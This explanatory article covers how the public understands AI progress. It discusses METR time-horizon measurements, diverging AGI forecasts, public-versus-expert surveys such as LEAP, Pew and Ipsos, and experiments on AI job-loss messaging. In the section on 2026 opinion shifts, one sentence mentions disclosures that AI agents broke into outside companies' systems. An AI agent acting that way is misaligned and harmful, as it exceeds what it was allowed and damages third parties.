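# Public understanding of AI progress and education for rapid change

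## What an AI trajectory is and what preparing for it would mean

Public understanding of AI progress is what people outside the field know about how artificial intelligence (AI) is changing, how quickly, and where the change may lead. Governments, schools, charities and AI companies try to improve it, mostly in the hope that people who expect a large change will prepare for it. The AI trajectory is the path of AI capability and use over time, including its speed and the range of futures that informed people think possible. Some researchers expect transformative AI within a few years, meaning AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. Many also use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work. Others think both are decades away, if they come at all.

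### Four things a person might know

The best-known AI systems are large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and that developers then train further by rewarding good answers. This further training, called reinforcement learning, works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains in a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

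Current AI systems have uneven abilities. By November 2026, the most advanced models were superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But Newsroom America reports that when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new tests for AI that same month, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

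Understanding the trajectory also means knowing how fast AI is changing. A person who tried a chatbot in 2023, caught it inventing a reference and never went back may remember the episode accurately and still have a badly outdated picture of AI. It also means knowing how much informed people disagree about what comes next, and on which points.

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills needed to understand, use and judge AI systems. Most definitions of it cover how these systems work and how they are used now, but include little about how fast AI is progressing or the disagreement about where it is heading. A course can therefore meet all its goals and still leave students with no idea of AI's trajectory.

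### Measuring the pace

The most widely quoted measure of speed is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then makes six independent runs at each task. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, running from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In its simplest form the curve is

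p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which p reaches 0.8, which works out at h divided by 4^(1/b). With b = 1 that is a quarter of the 50% figure, and this is why two correct headlines about one model can differ by hours.

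People easily misread the number. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours; AI agents usually finish them much faster. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the horizon does not imply a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. Task length is based on how long a newcomer with little knowledge of the project would take, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's working day. Real jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

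The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double if it keeps growing at the same proportional rate. From 2019 through 2025 horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, one forecaster's account of guessing too low for 2026. The pace has since picked up. METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on coverage by The Information, gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, which would mean about a tenfold rise in a year. Faisal adds that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

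That last figure calls for caution, because in May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. To find where a curve crosses 50%, a tester needs plenty of tasks longer than the crossing point, and long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. In January METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more in a suite of 228, and had timed people on only five of them. The November suite helps because it includes much longer tasks, but a work week is far above the old 16-hour limit, and the title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper includes the phrase "getting harder to measure".

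Outside analysts have tested how reliable these estimates are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that, for AI, tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally difficult, while difficulty climbs steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. It is safer for a teacher to say "it has been doubling every few months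 on these tests" than "it can now do a week's work".

Even the safer sentence describes performance on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of its own researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such company data as proof that the famous charts mislead. He estimates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and an adjusted 16 minutes inside OpenAI, while projections from test scores are 33 to 41 times longer. Some of that gap arises because tasks are measured by how long they take a person, and an expert who knows the project may work up to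 ten times faster than the newcomer METR uses for comparison, but this doesn't explain all of it. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the test trend would predict, so the gap between test and workplace performance is widening. Still, the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which is fast by any ordinary standard.

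### How far apart the forecasts are

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario AI 2027, brought its forecast dates sharply forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher", probably in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones, which quotes her, adds that even in the AI safety community, most people think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

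Slower forecasts are just as easy to document. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The typical expert put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. In September, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told reporters that AI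 would need years, if not decades, to match human skills across the board. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that today's systems are "nowhere near" doing so. Both appear in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

This gap comes partly from definitions, since the institute's AGI has to master every desk-based occupation, and cheaply, while a superhuman AI researcher has to master only one. It also comes partly from timing, because the survey closed six months before the evidence that moved the AI Futures group. On 5 November, METR published that evidence in a study of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR found that the company's benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its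 own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

The rest of the gap is real disagreement about what such findings mean. If AI speeds up AI research, and the better AI speeds it up again, progress could keep accelerating. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations: the true speed-up could be anything from 1.3 to 3 times, the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a similar metric on its own models, found only a small increase in the rate of progress. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth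 in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Sceptics add that investment may not continue at this rate, and that skill at checkable tasks may not carry over to judgment.

Track records do not settle the matter. On the narrow question of test scores, forecasters have recently expected slower progress than occurred. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. Forecasters who expect fast progress were surprised too. Less than three months before their November update, the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that they now infer from METR's study. They also revise their dates sharply. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in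 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had already brought the expected arrival of a fully automated programmer forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. A teacher who presented either 2027 or 2050 as the answer would be passing on one camp's current guess, but she can teach as fact who forecast what, on which date, under which definition and for what reason.

### What preparing would mean

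Preparedness has three levels, and an effort to inform people can improve one without improving the others. At the individual level, a bookkeeper whose firm is trying out AI agents might spend this year learning to audit accounts prepared by software. Institutions such as schools and employers can also prepare. A secondary school, for example, might move some graded coursework into supervised sessions and review the decision every year. Voters can support or oppose policies. CBS News reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 that they would introduce a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and a constituent could write to a member of Congress for or against it. A voter could also prepare without supporting a ban, for example by supporting only OpenAI's proposal that governments require AI companies to publish indicators of how far AI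 is speeding up its own development.

The range of forecasts affects which actions make sense. Dropping out of a medical degree is reasonable only if the fastest forecasts are right, and ignoring AI in a thirty-year career plan only if the slowest are. An annual review of a school's assessment rules takes little effort and is useful in either case. Waiting for experts to agree could leave too little time to prepare, because laws and curricula take years to change and the fast forecasts allow perhaps one year.

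### How a survey experiment works

Much of the evidence on whether information changes minds comes from survey experiments. Researchers randomly assign participants either to a treatment group, which gets information such as a text, a video or a single fact, or to a control group, which gets something unrelated or nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar on average in age, politics, prior interest in AI and everything else, so the researchers can attribute a difference in the answers to the treatment.

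In a hypothetical experiment, a thousand people read about recent AI progress and a thousand read about gardening. Afterwards, 46% of the first group and 40% of the second say they expect AI to change their job within five years, so the estimated effect is 6 percentage points. With groups this size, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4 points. The researchers could be fairly sure that the text had an effect, but its size could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 10 points.

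The experiment did not show that readers understood more. If the text contained only the 2027 forecast and readers moved their own guesses earlier, the experiment measured persuasion. A test of understanding would ask readers what range of dates experts give and why the experts differ, then mark the answers against the published forecasts.

Behaviour is even harder to measure. Ticking a box that says "I plan to retrain" takes almost no effort, while retraining takes money, free evenings and a course worth taking. Respondents also usually tick the box minutes after reading, when the text is fresh and they may have guessed what the researchers hope to find. Stronger studies repeat the questions weeks later, or offer respondents a choice that takes time or money, such as enrolling in a class or giving part of their survey payment to a campaign. To study institutions, researchers would have to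 randomise whole schools or firms and then look at what they did, which is slow and expensive.

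## What surveys show people know and expect

To find out whether the public underestimates AI, researchers have to ask the public and experts identically worded questions at about the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute does this every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which also produced the experts' median date of 2050 for AGI. LEAP asks for numerical forecasts that can be checked later, such as the share of American working hours that AI will assist in 2030. Its participants include 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy organisations, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

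Those 1,400 are not typical Americans. The institute first invited about 2,600 people from CloudResearch Connect, a site that recruits paid survey-takers, choosing those who had stuck with its earlier projects, which took a lot of effort over several weeks. It then recruited extra Republicans over 50 and extra people whose education ended with high school, and weighted the answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. The weighting does not correct for curiosity, and someone willing to spend half an hour writing forecasts for $8 probably follows the news more closely than most people do. The gap between experts and the whole population may therefore be wider than LEAP's figures suggest. Carelessness does not seem to explain the gap. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public whose forecasting records in other studies were good with those whose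 records were poor, and neither group systematically expected more progress.

### The same questions for experts and the public

In 2025 the experts expected more from AI than the public did on most subjects. The figures below come from Murphy and colleagues and the institute's summary, *Introducing LEAP*, except those on companionship, which come from Stanford HAI's annual collection of AI statistics, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). All are medians except those in the last row, which are averages. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days.

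| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| US working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| US adults using AI for companionship every day, 2040 | 30% | 20% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI's impact by 2040 at least equals that of electricity or cars | 63% | 43% |

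In its list of highlights, Stanford HAI mistakenly gives the experts' 2030 forecast for working hours as 80%. The correct figure is 18%, which appears later in the same chapter and in Murphy and colleagues. The error makes the gap between the experts and the public look like 70 points instead of 8. Both groups also saw a starting value of 2% before they answered. The institute had taken that value from a draft study whose later version puts it nearer 4%. The low starting value may have pulled both forecasts down, but it can't explain why the public's is lower than the experts'.

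*Introducing LEAP* reports that the public expected less AI progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts, about the same in 9% and more in 21%. Of the 68 forecasts that Stanford HAI counts, that works out at 48, 6 and 14. Where the two groups differed, then, the public expected slower progress in 48 of 62 cases, or 77%. Stanford HAI gives this last figure as 71%, which is the share of all the forecasts, including those where the groups agreed.

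This lopsided count makes the two groups sound further apart than they are, because it compares only their medians. A randomly chosen expert expects faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. The public also thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would solve one of the great open problems in mathematics, yet forecast lower scores than the experts did on FrontierMath, which is far easier. People seem to have answered each question based on what it brought to mind, rather than on a settled view of how capable AI will be.

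In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used its LEAP survey to ask about METR's time horizon, specifically when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

The public's forecast of 2037 for an 8-hour 80% horizon looks odd beside its short-range forecast. When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4. That forecast implies one doubling in about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes less than one and a half more doublings, but the public expected it to take another ten years. At the doubling time of roughly 3.6 months that Faisal reported in November, it would take about five months, provided the 80% horizon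 grows as fast as the 50% horizon. The experts' medians also imply a sharp slowdown, though a milder one.

Answers like these could come from exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large a steadily doubling quantity will become, or from a considered belief that progress will soon stall. Medians don't distinguish between the two explanations or show how any one person reasoned. They do show that a lesson might help with longer forecasts, because people who can make a sensible guess about December may still have no idea what the same growth rate implies for the year after.

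The public's view of AI's importance also changed little, even though the technology changed a lot. In the summer of 2025 and again the following spring, LEAP asked people to rate AI's impact by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Over those nine months, the public's average rating rose from 7.18 to 7.25, while experts went from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups moved further from the public, especially superforecasters.

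### Why other surveys found early dates

Older surveys weaken the claim that people underestimate AI. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans when machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. They report in *High-level machine intelligence* that the median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. To compare these answers with a 2016 survey of AI researchers, Zhang and Dafoe fitted a smooth curve through each person's three probabilities and averaged the curves for each group. The average curve crossed 50% in 2026 for the public and in 2061 for the researchers.

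In 2023 the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) found that the American public expected advanced AI even sooner. The typical guess was that AGI would arrive in two years, and human-level AI and superintelligence in five. About a third of respondents believed AGI already existed.

A year later, Swedes gave almost the opposite answer. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited a random sample of 4,046 adults and got 1,026 replies. Most (72%) said AI would not lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and about 13% expected such machines within ten years.

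The three surveys did not measure the same thing, so national temperament probably doesn't explain all of the difference in their results. AIMS did not define its terms, so a respondent who had just watched ChatGPT write a poem, a legal letter and a recipe could reasonably call it "general" and answer that AGI was already here. LEAP's definition rules out that reading because it covers every desk-based occupation. The Swedish wording sets an even higher bar, since "all types of jobs" includes nursing and roofing.

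Zhang and Dafoe doubt that differing definitions explain why their respondents gave much earlier dates than researchers did. They thought the gap was too large for that, and a small 2017 pilot survey with another definition had also produced early dates. But the pilot's definition required only computers with the intelligence of an average human being, while the researchers' definition required machines better than all humans at all tasks. The pilot therefore doesn't rule out that researchers gave later dates because their definition was harder to meet.

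Small changes in wording also affect experts' answers. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task, and do so more cheaply, by 2047. When the question was whether machines could fully automate every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two answers should be similar, but they were 69 years apart. If specialists are this sensitive to phrasing, one date from one public survey is weak evidence of what the public believes.

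The format of the answer matters too, because the same uncertain belief could be recorded as an early date in one survey and as "never" in the other. Zhang and Dafoe supplied the years and asked for probabilities. Someone with no idea might answer about 50% for 2028, and the fitted curve would then give an early date. The Swedish researchers began with a yes-or-no question and asked for a date only from those who said yes. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would choose "will not", and the analysis would record her as expecting it never to happen.

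AIMS shows that answers can depend on whether a question asks about support or opposition. When asked about support for government regulation that slows AI, 71% of respondents were in favour. That leaves at most 29% to oppose it, but 37% were opposed when asked about opposition instead, because some people agree with whatever statement they are shown.

Even a careful team can misreport what its question measured. LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked people to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one as closest to reality in 2030. The first report presented the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. This is like treating a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote as a 55% chance that she will win. The blogger titotal explains the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the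 LEAP survey* and adds that many respondents probably misread the long, complicated question. The institute corrected its wording.

When LEAP asks about a concrete quantity in a given year, Americans forecast less progress than experts do. This doesn't mean that people in general expect AI to advance slowly, because they often expect vaguely defined milestones very soon. The experts may also be wrong. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts come true, the public's guess of 2026 will have been much closer than the researchers' guess of 2061. Even then, the public's guess would be weak evidence of understanding, since an uninformed guess can be close by chance.

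### Slower progress and more harm

People who expect AI to advance slowly are no less worried about it. In LEAP's spring 2026 wave, 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Experts were also more likely than the public to say that AI would make people better at hard decisions (58.3% compared with 36.9%).

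The Pew Research Center found much larger gaps between experts and the public in 2024, when it surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts chosen from authors and presenters at AI conferences. In Stanford HAI's comparison of the answers, 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. The figures were 69% and 21% for the economy, and 84% and 44% for medical care. Among the public, 64% thought AI would mean fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. Some of the experts' optimism may reflect who chooses to work on AI rather than what they know.

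People can expect slower AI progress than experts do and still expect harm without contradicting themselves, because how good AI becomes, how widely firms use it and who gains from it are separate matters. Workers can lose their jobs to a mediocre system if it is cheap enough. A call-centre worker may expect a chatbot to handle complaints badly and expect her employer to install it anyway. In the 2018 survey, when Americans thought high-level machine intelligence was ten years off, 34% thought it would be harmful on balance, including 12% who chose the worst option, which mentioned possible human extinction. Many still expect harm now that they forecast slower progress than experts. Teaching people more accurate dates may therefore leave their hopes and fears unchanged.

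People also judge AI differently depending on its use, so a single question about AI "overall" combines hopes for some uses with fears about others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two American surveys from 2026 that together asked about AI's effects in 13 areas over the next ten years. For medical research, 57% expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one, compared with 6% and 69% for privacy and data security. In Sweden, 83% of respondents expected major medical breakthroughs, most of them within ten years.

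Many people expect AI to threaten other people's jobs but not their own. In a 2025 survey of 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 56% of respondents thought AI was not likely to replace their own job within five years, and 11% thought it very likely. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29% of American adults worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. By the summer, 58% expected AI to be bad for employment in general. Someone who thinks only other people's jobs are at risk has a reason to vote for unemployment insurance but little reason to retrain.

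Policy preferences follow a similar pattern. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public for economic forecasts and for their views on what governments should do. All five groups had the same median forecast for economic growth, 2.5% a year, but they favoured different policies. Experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining workers. The public supported those too, but also wanted a job guarantee and a universal basic income. People may doubt that retraining would help them enough, or they may like the idea of a guaranteed income with or without AI. We can't tell which from the growth forecasts alone, and teaching people the experts' forecast would not settle who should bear the cost.

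### Feeling informed and being informed

Most surveys rely on people's own judgment of whether they understand AI. In Ipsos' surveys, more than half of respondents say they have a good understanding of what AI is. That share has stayed about the same since 2022, even though AI has changed enormously. Someone who felt well informed in 2022 and has learned nothing about AI since could give the same answer today.

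Tests suggest that people know less about AI than they say they do. In a survey experiment on AI and jobs, only 24% of participants knew that language models work by prediction. That experiment and Ipsos' surveys had different participants, so the gap between "more than half" and 24% is only a rough guide to overconfidence. A proper measure would ask people how well they understand AI and then quiz the same people. LEAP comes closest to testing what people know about AI's trajectory, because its forecasts can be checked on a set date. METR's results had exceeded the public's forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey closed.

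People can also hear a lot about AI without understanding it. The share of Americans who told Pew they had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. They may also misjudge how much AI they use. Stanford HAI notes that people can only report the AI they notice, so they may leave out the systems inside navigation and recommendation software.

The Swedish survey provides the best evidence on whether people who feel informed about AI have different expectations of it. Fors Connolly and colleagues used a statistical method to sort respondents into three groups by their pattern of answers. Optimists, 47% of the sample, expected medical advances and few harms. An ambivalent 42% expected medical advances along with mass unemployment, damage to democracy and superintelligence beyond human control. The remaining 11%, the sceptics, expected few benefits or harms. People who rated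 their own knowledge highly had 2.8 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics.

Among people who thought a development would happen, self-rated knowledge had no significant correlation with the date they expected for five of the six developments. The exception was uncontrollable superintelligence, where the correlation was 0.14 and people who rated their knowledge higher gave slightly later dates. Education had no significant correlation with any of the dates. Swedes who feel they know about AI are more hopeful than others, but they don't share a distinct timetable, as one would expect if very few people have ever learned one.

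More of the Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected AI to do all jobs as well as humans (28%). These results aren't necessarily contradictory, since a system could outthink people and still be unable to fix a boiler. More likely, though, many respondents had seen uncontrollable superintelligence in films but first encountered the idea of AI doing all jobs in the questionnaire. Fors Connolly and colleagues say it is unclear how informed such guesses are.

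### Differences between countries

Respondents in Asia, especially in China and Southeast Asia, expect more from AI and fear it less than Americans and Europeans do. In Ipsos' survey of 23,216 adults in spring 2025, more than 80% of people in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore said AI would profoundly change their lives within three to five years. Respondents in China and Indonesia were among the most excited, and fewer than half were nervous. Respondents in North America and most of Europe were more nervous and less excited.

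Worldwide, optimism and anxiety about AI both rose. The share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks went from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and the share who said these products made them nervous reached 52%. In India, nervousness rose 14 points in a year while excitement rose 2. A campaign to make Indians take AI seriously would have reached people who were already growing anxious for other reasons.

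Countries divide differently on how they expect AI to affect jobs. In another Ipsos survey, conducted for Google, more than 60% of respondents in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and India thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminated. In the United States and Canada, about two-thirds expected it to eliminate jobs. Wealth alone doesn't explain the difference, since Japan and South Korea are rich countries and Nigeria is not.

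Some of the contrast comes from who answers the surveys. The University of Melbourne surveyed employees in 47 countries online, and more than 80% in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they used AI regularly at work, against about half in most of North America and Europe. But the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than the population, and online surveys more easily reach people with good internet access, who are also more likely to use AI. The university reports that the country differences remain after adjusting for age and education. This reduces the concern about who was sampled, but no adjustment can supply the opinions of people who are not online.

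Trust in government to regulate AI varies between countries even more than expectations do. In Ipsos' survey, 81% of respondents in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States, the lowest figure of any country surveyed. The wording of the question matters here too. When Pew asked Americans whether they trusted their government to regulate AI *effectively*, 44% said yes. On either figure, Americans would be far more suspicious than Singaporeans of an official leaflet about AI. Most of the detailed evidence on what people expect comes from the United States, where trust is unusually low, so its results may not apply to Singapore or Indonesia.

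### Whether expectations moved in 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a panel of American adults about AI between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and again between 16 June and 19 July. Each survey had about 1,300 respondents, and 1,241 people took part in both. Their overall view of AI barely changed. The share who expected it to have a negative impact on the country over ten years fell from 41.9% to 39.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so opinion may have slightly improved, slightly worsened or not changed. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65.4% to 67.9%, also within the margin of error.

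Individual answers changed even though the average held steady. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else. Some of that movement is noise, since people use a five-point scale a little differently from one month to the next, and some is probably real change in both directions that cancelled out. Either way, many Americans hold their view of AI loosely, which suggests that a teacher could change their minds but that the change might not last.

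Opinion moved a great deal on one subject, new data centres. Opposition to building them in the respondent's own area rose from 48.9% to 60.6% in four months, with increases of 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. People can apparently turn against the buildings that AI runs on without changing their minds about AI. Residents can see a data centre from the road, connect it with their electricity bills and object to it at a council meeting, but they can't do the same with the ten-year impact of AI on the United States.

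Annenberg's second survey ended on 19 July, before most of the year's disclosures that AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems and before the public warnings from laboratory staff in September. Its results therefore don't measure how people reacted to either, but they can serve as a baseline for a later survey with the same questions.

Subtracting one survey's result from the other's would reveal a change in opinion only if the change were large enough. With two full samples of this size, Annenberg can't distinguish a shift of less than about five percentage points from chance. Surveying the same people both times lowers that threshold to a little under four points, which is still too high to detect a scandal that turned 2% of Americans against AI.

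Even if an autumn survey found a jump of ten points, it would not prove that the break-ins caused it. There would be no control group, because everyone lived through the same months and the same news, including layoffs, product launches, election advertising and power prices. The rise in opposition to data centres, for example, is large, statistically solid and spread across both parties, but Annenberg's figures don't show whether local building plans, electricity bills or a national campaign produced it. The season can also affect answers. Between the spring and summer surveys, the share of Americans who said they had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, possibly because schools and colleges had closed for the summer.

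Separating people who had heard about the break-ins from those who had not would help only a little, because people who follow AI news closely are younger, use AI more and may already have held different opinions. Repeated interviewing can also affect the results, since someone who answered questions about AI in March may notice AI stories in April that she would otherwise have skipped. A stronger design would randomly assign people in advance to be interviewed in either the first or second week of a survey. If the story broke between the two rounds of interviews, the groups would differ only by chance and by what had happened that week. Researchers cannot schedule this, but it is more likely to happen with monthly panels such as LEAP than with surveys four months apart.

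Even a clean result might show only that the break-ins had alarmed people, unless both the earlier and later surveys included questions with right answers.

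## Two experiments that told people what AI would do to jobs

Survey experiments can show what changed people's minds, which polls taken before and after an event can't. Two large ones tested whether reading about AI and jobs makes people more worried, and whether they then want their government to act.

### A year for the end of many jobs

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could take over many kinds of work, including programming, legal clerking, teaching and nursing. The year given was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group, the control, saw no timeline. Menon and Zhang call the technology "transformative AI", though the texts were about job losses rather than change on the scale of the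 industrial revolution.

Everyone then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, and rated how worried they were about losing work. They also gave their views on policies including limits on automation, public money for retraining and a universal basic income (UC Merced, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025).

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports in its abstract that shorter timelines generally raised neither concern about job loss nor support for any of the three policies. If urgency pushed people to act, those who read "2026" would have been the most worried and the most supportive of new policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups of readers and compared them with the control group, the readers were more concerned about technological unemployment but no more supportive of the policies. Only the 2060 text significantly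 raised worry on its own.

### Why only the 2060 text raised worry

Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. They did not test this, and their other results only partly support it. Respondents barely changed their estimates of when jobs would be automated, as you would expect if they didn't believe the texts. But someone who already expected automation within two years would not have changed their estimate after reading "2026" either, and should have been relieved to read "2060". Such people exist, since the typical American guess in the 2023 AIMS survey was that AGI would arrive in two years.

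An earlier experiment tested one part of credibility, the authority of the source. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, gave American workers a figure for the risk of automation in their occupation. They told some that it came from expert economists at Oxford and others that it came from people in similar jobs. The label made little difference, and the figure attributed to fellow workers had, if anything, more effect on views about redistribution. Attributing a forecast to experts may therefore not help much. People could still reject a date because it sounds absurd, whoever gives it.

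Menon and Zhang also draw on construal level theory, but their results don't fit its usual prediction. According to this psychological theory, people picture events that are near in time concretely and distant ones abstractly, so a near threat should feel more real.

Chance is a simpler explanation. All three texts may have raised worry by about the same small amount, with only one estimate reaching statistical significance. If worry were a yes-or-no question and each text really raised it by 5 percentage points, each would have about a 42% chance of giving a significant result with groups of this size, so one significant result out of three would be unremarkable. To show that 2060 is more worrying than 2026, researchers would have to compare those two groups directly and find a significant difference. This experiment doesn't give teachers good reason to conclude that distant dates work better.

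Readers also had good reason to doubt the 2026 text. In December 2025, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues wrote in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* that there was still no systematic evidence of widespread job loss from AI. The three texts gave three different years for the same event, so at least two had to be wrong. Menon and Zhang say their results suggest that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn", but a respondent who ignored a single unexplained date had not necessarily failed to learn anything.

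### What a finding of no effect can exclude

An experiment can miss an effect because the effect doesn't exist or because the groups are too small. Statisticians work out the number of people needed in each group with a standard formula:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

p is the share of people who would say yes anyway, and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, at which an experiment with no true effect gives a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, so the researchers would detect a true difference of size d four times out of five.

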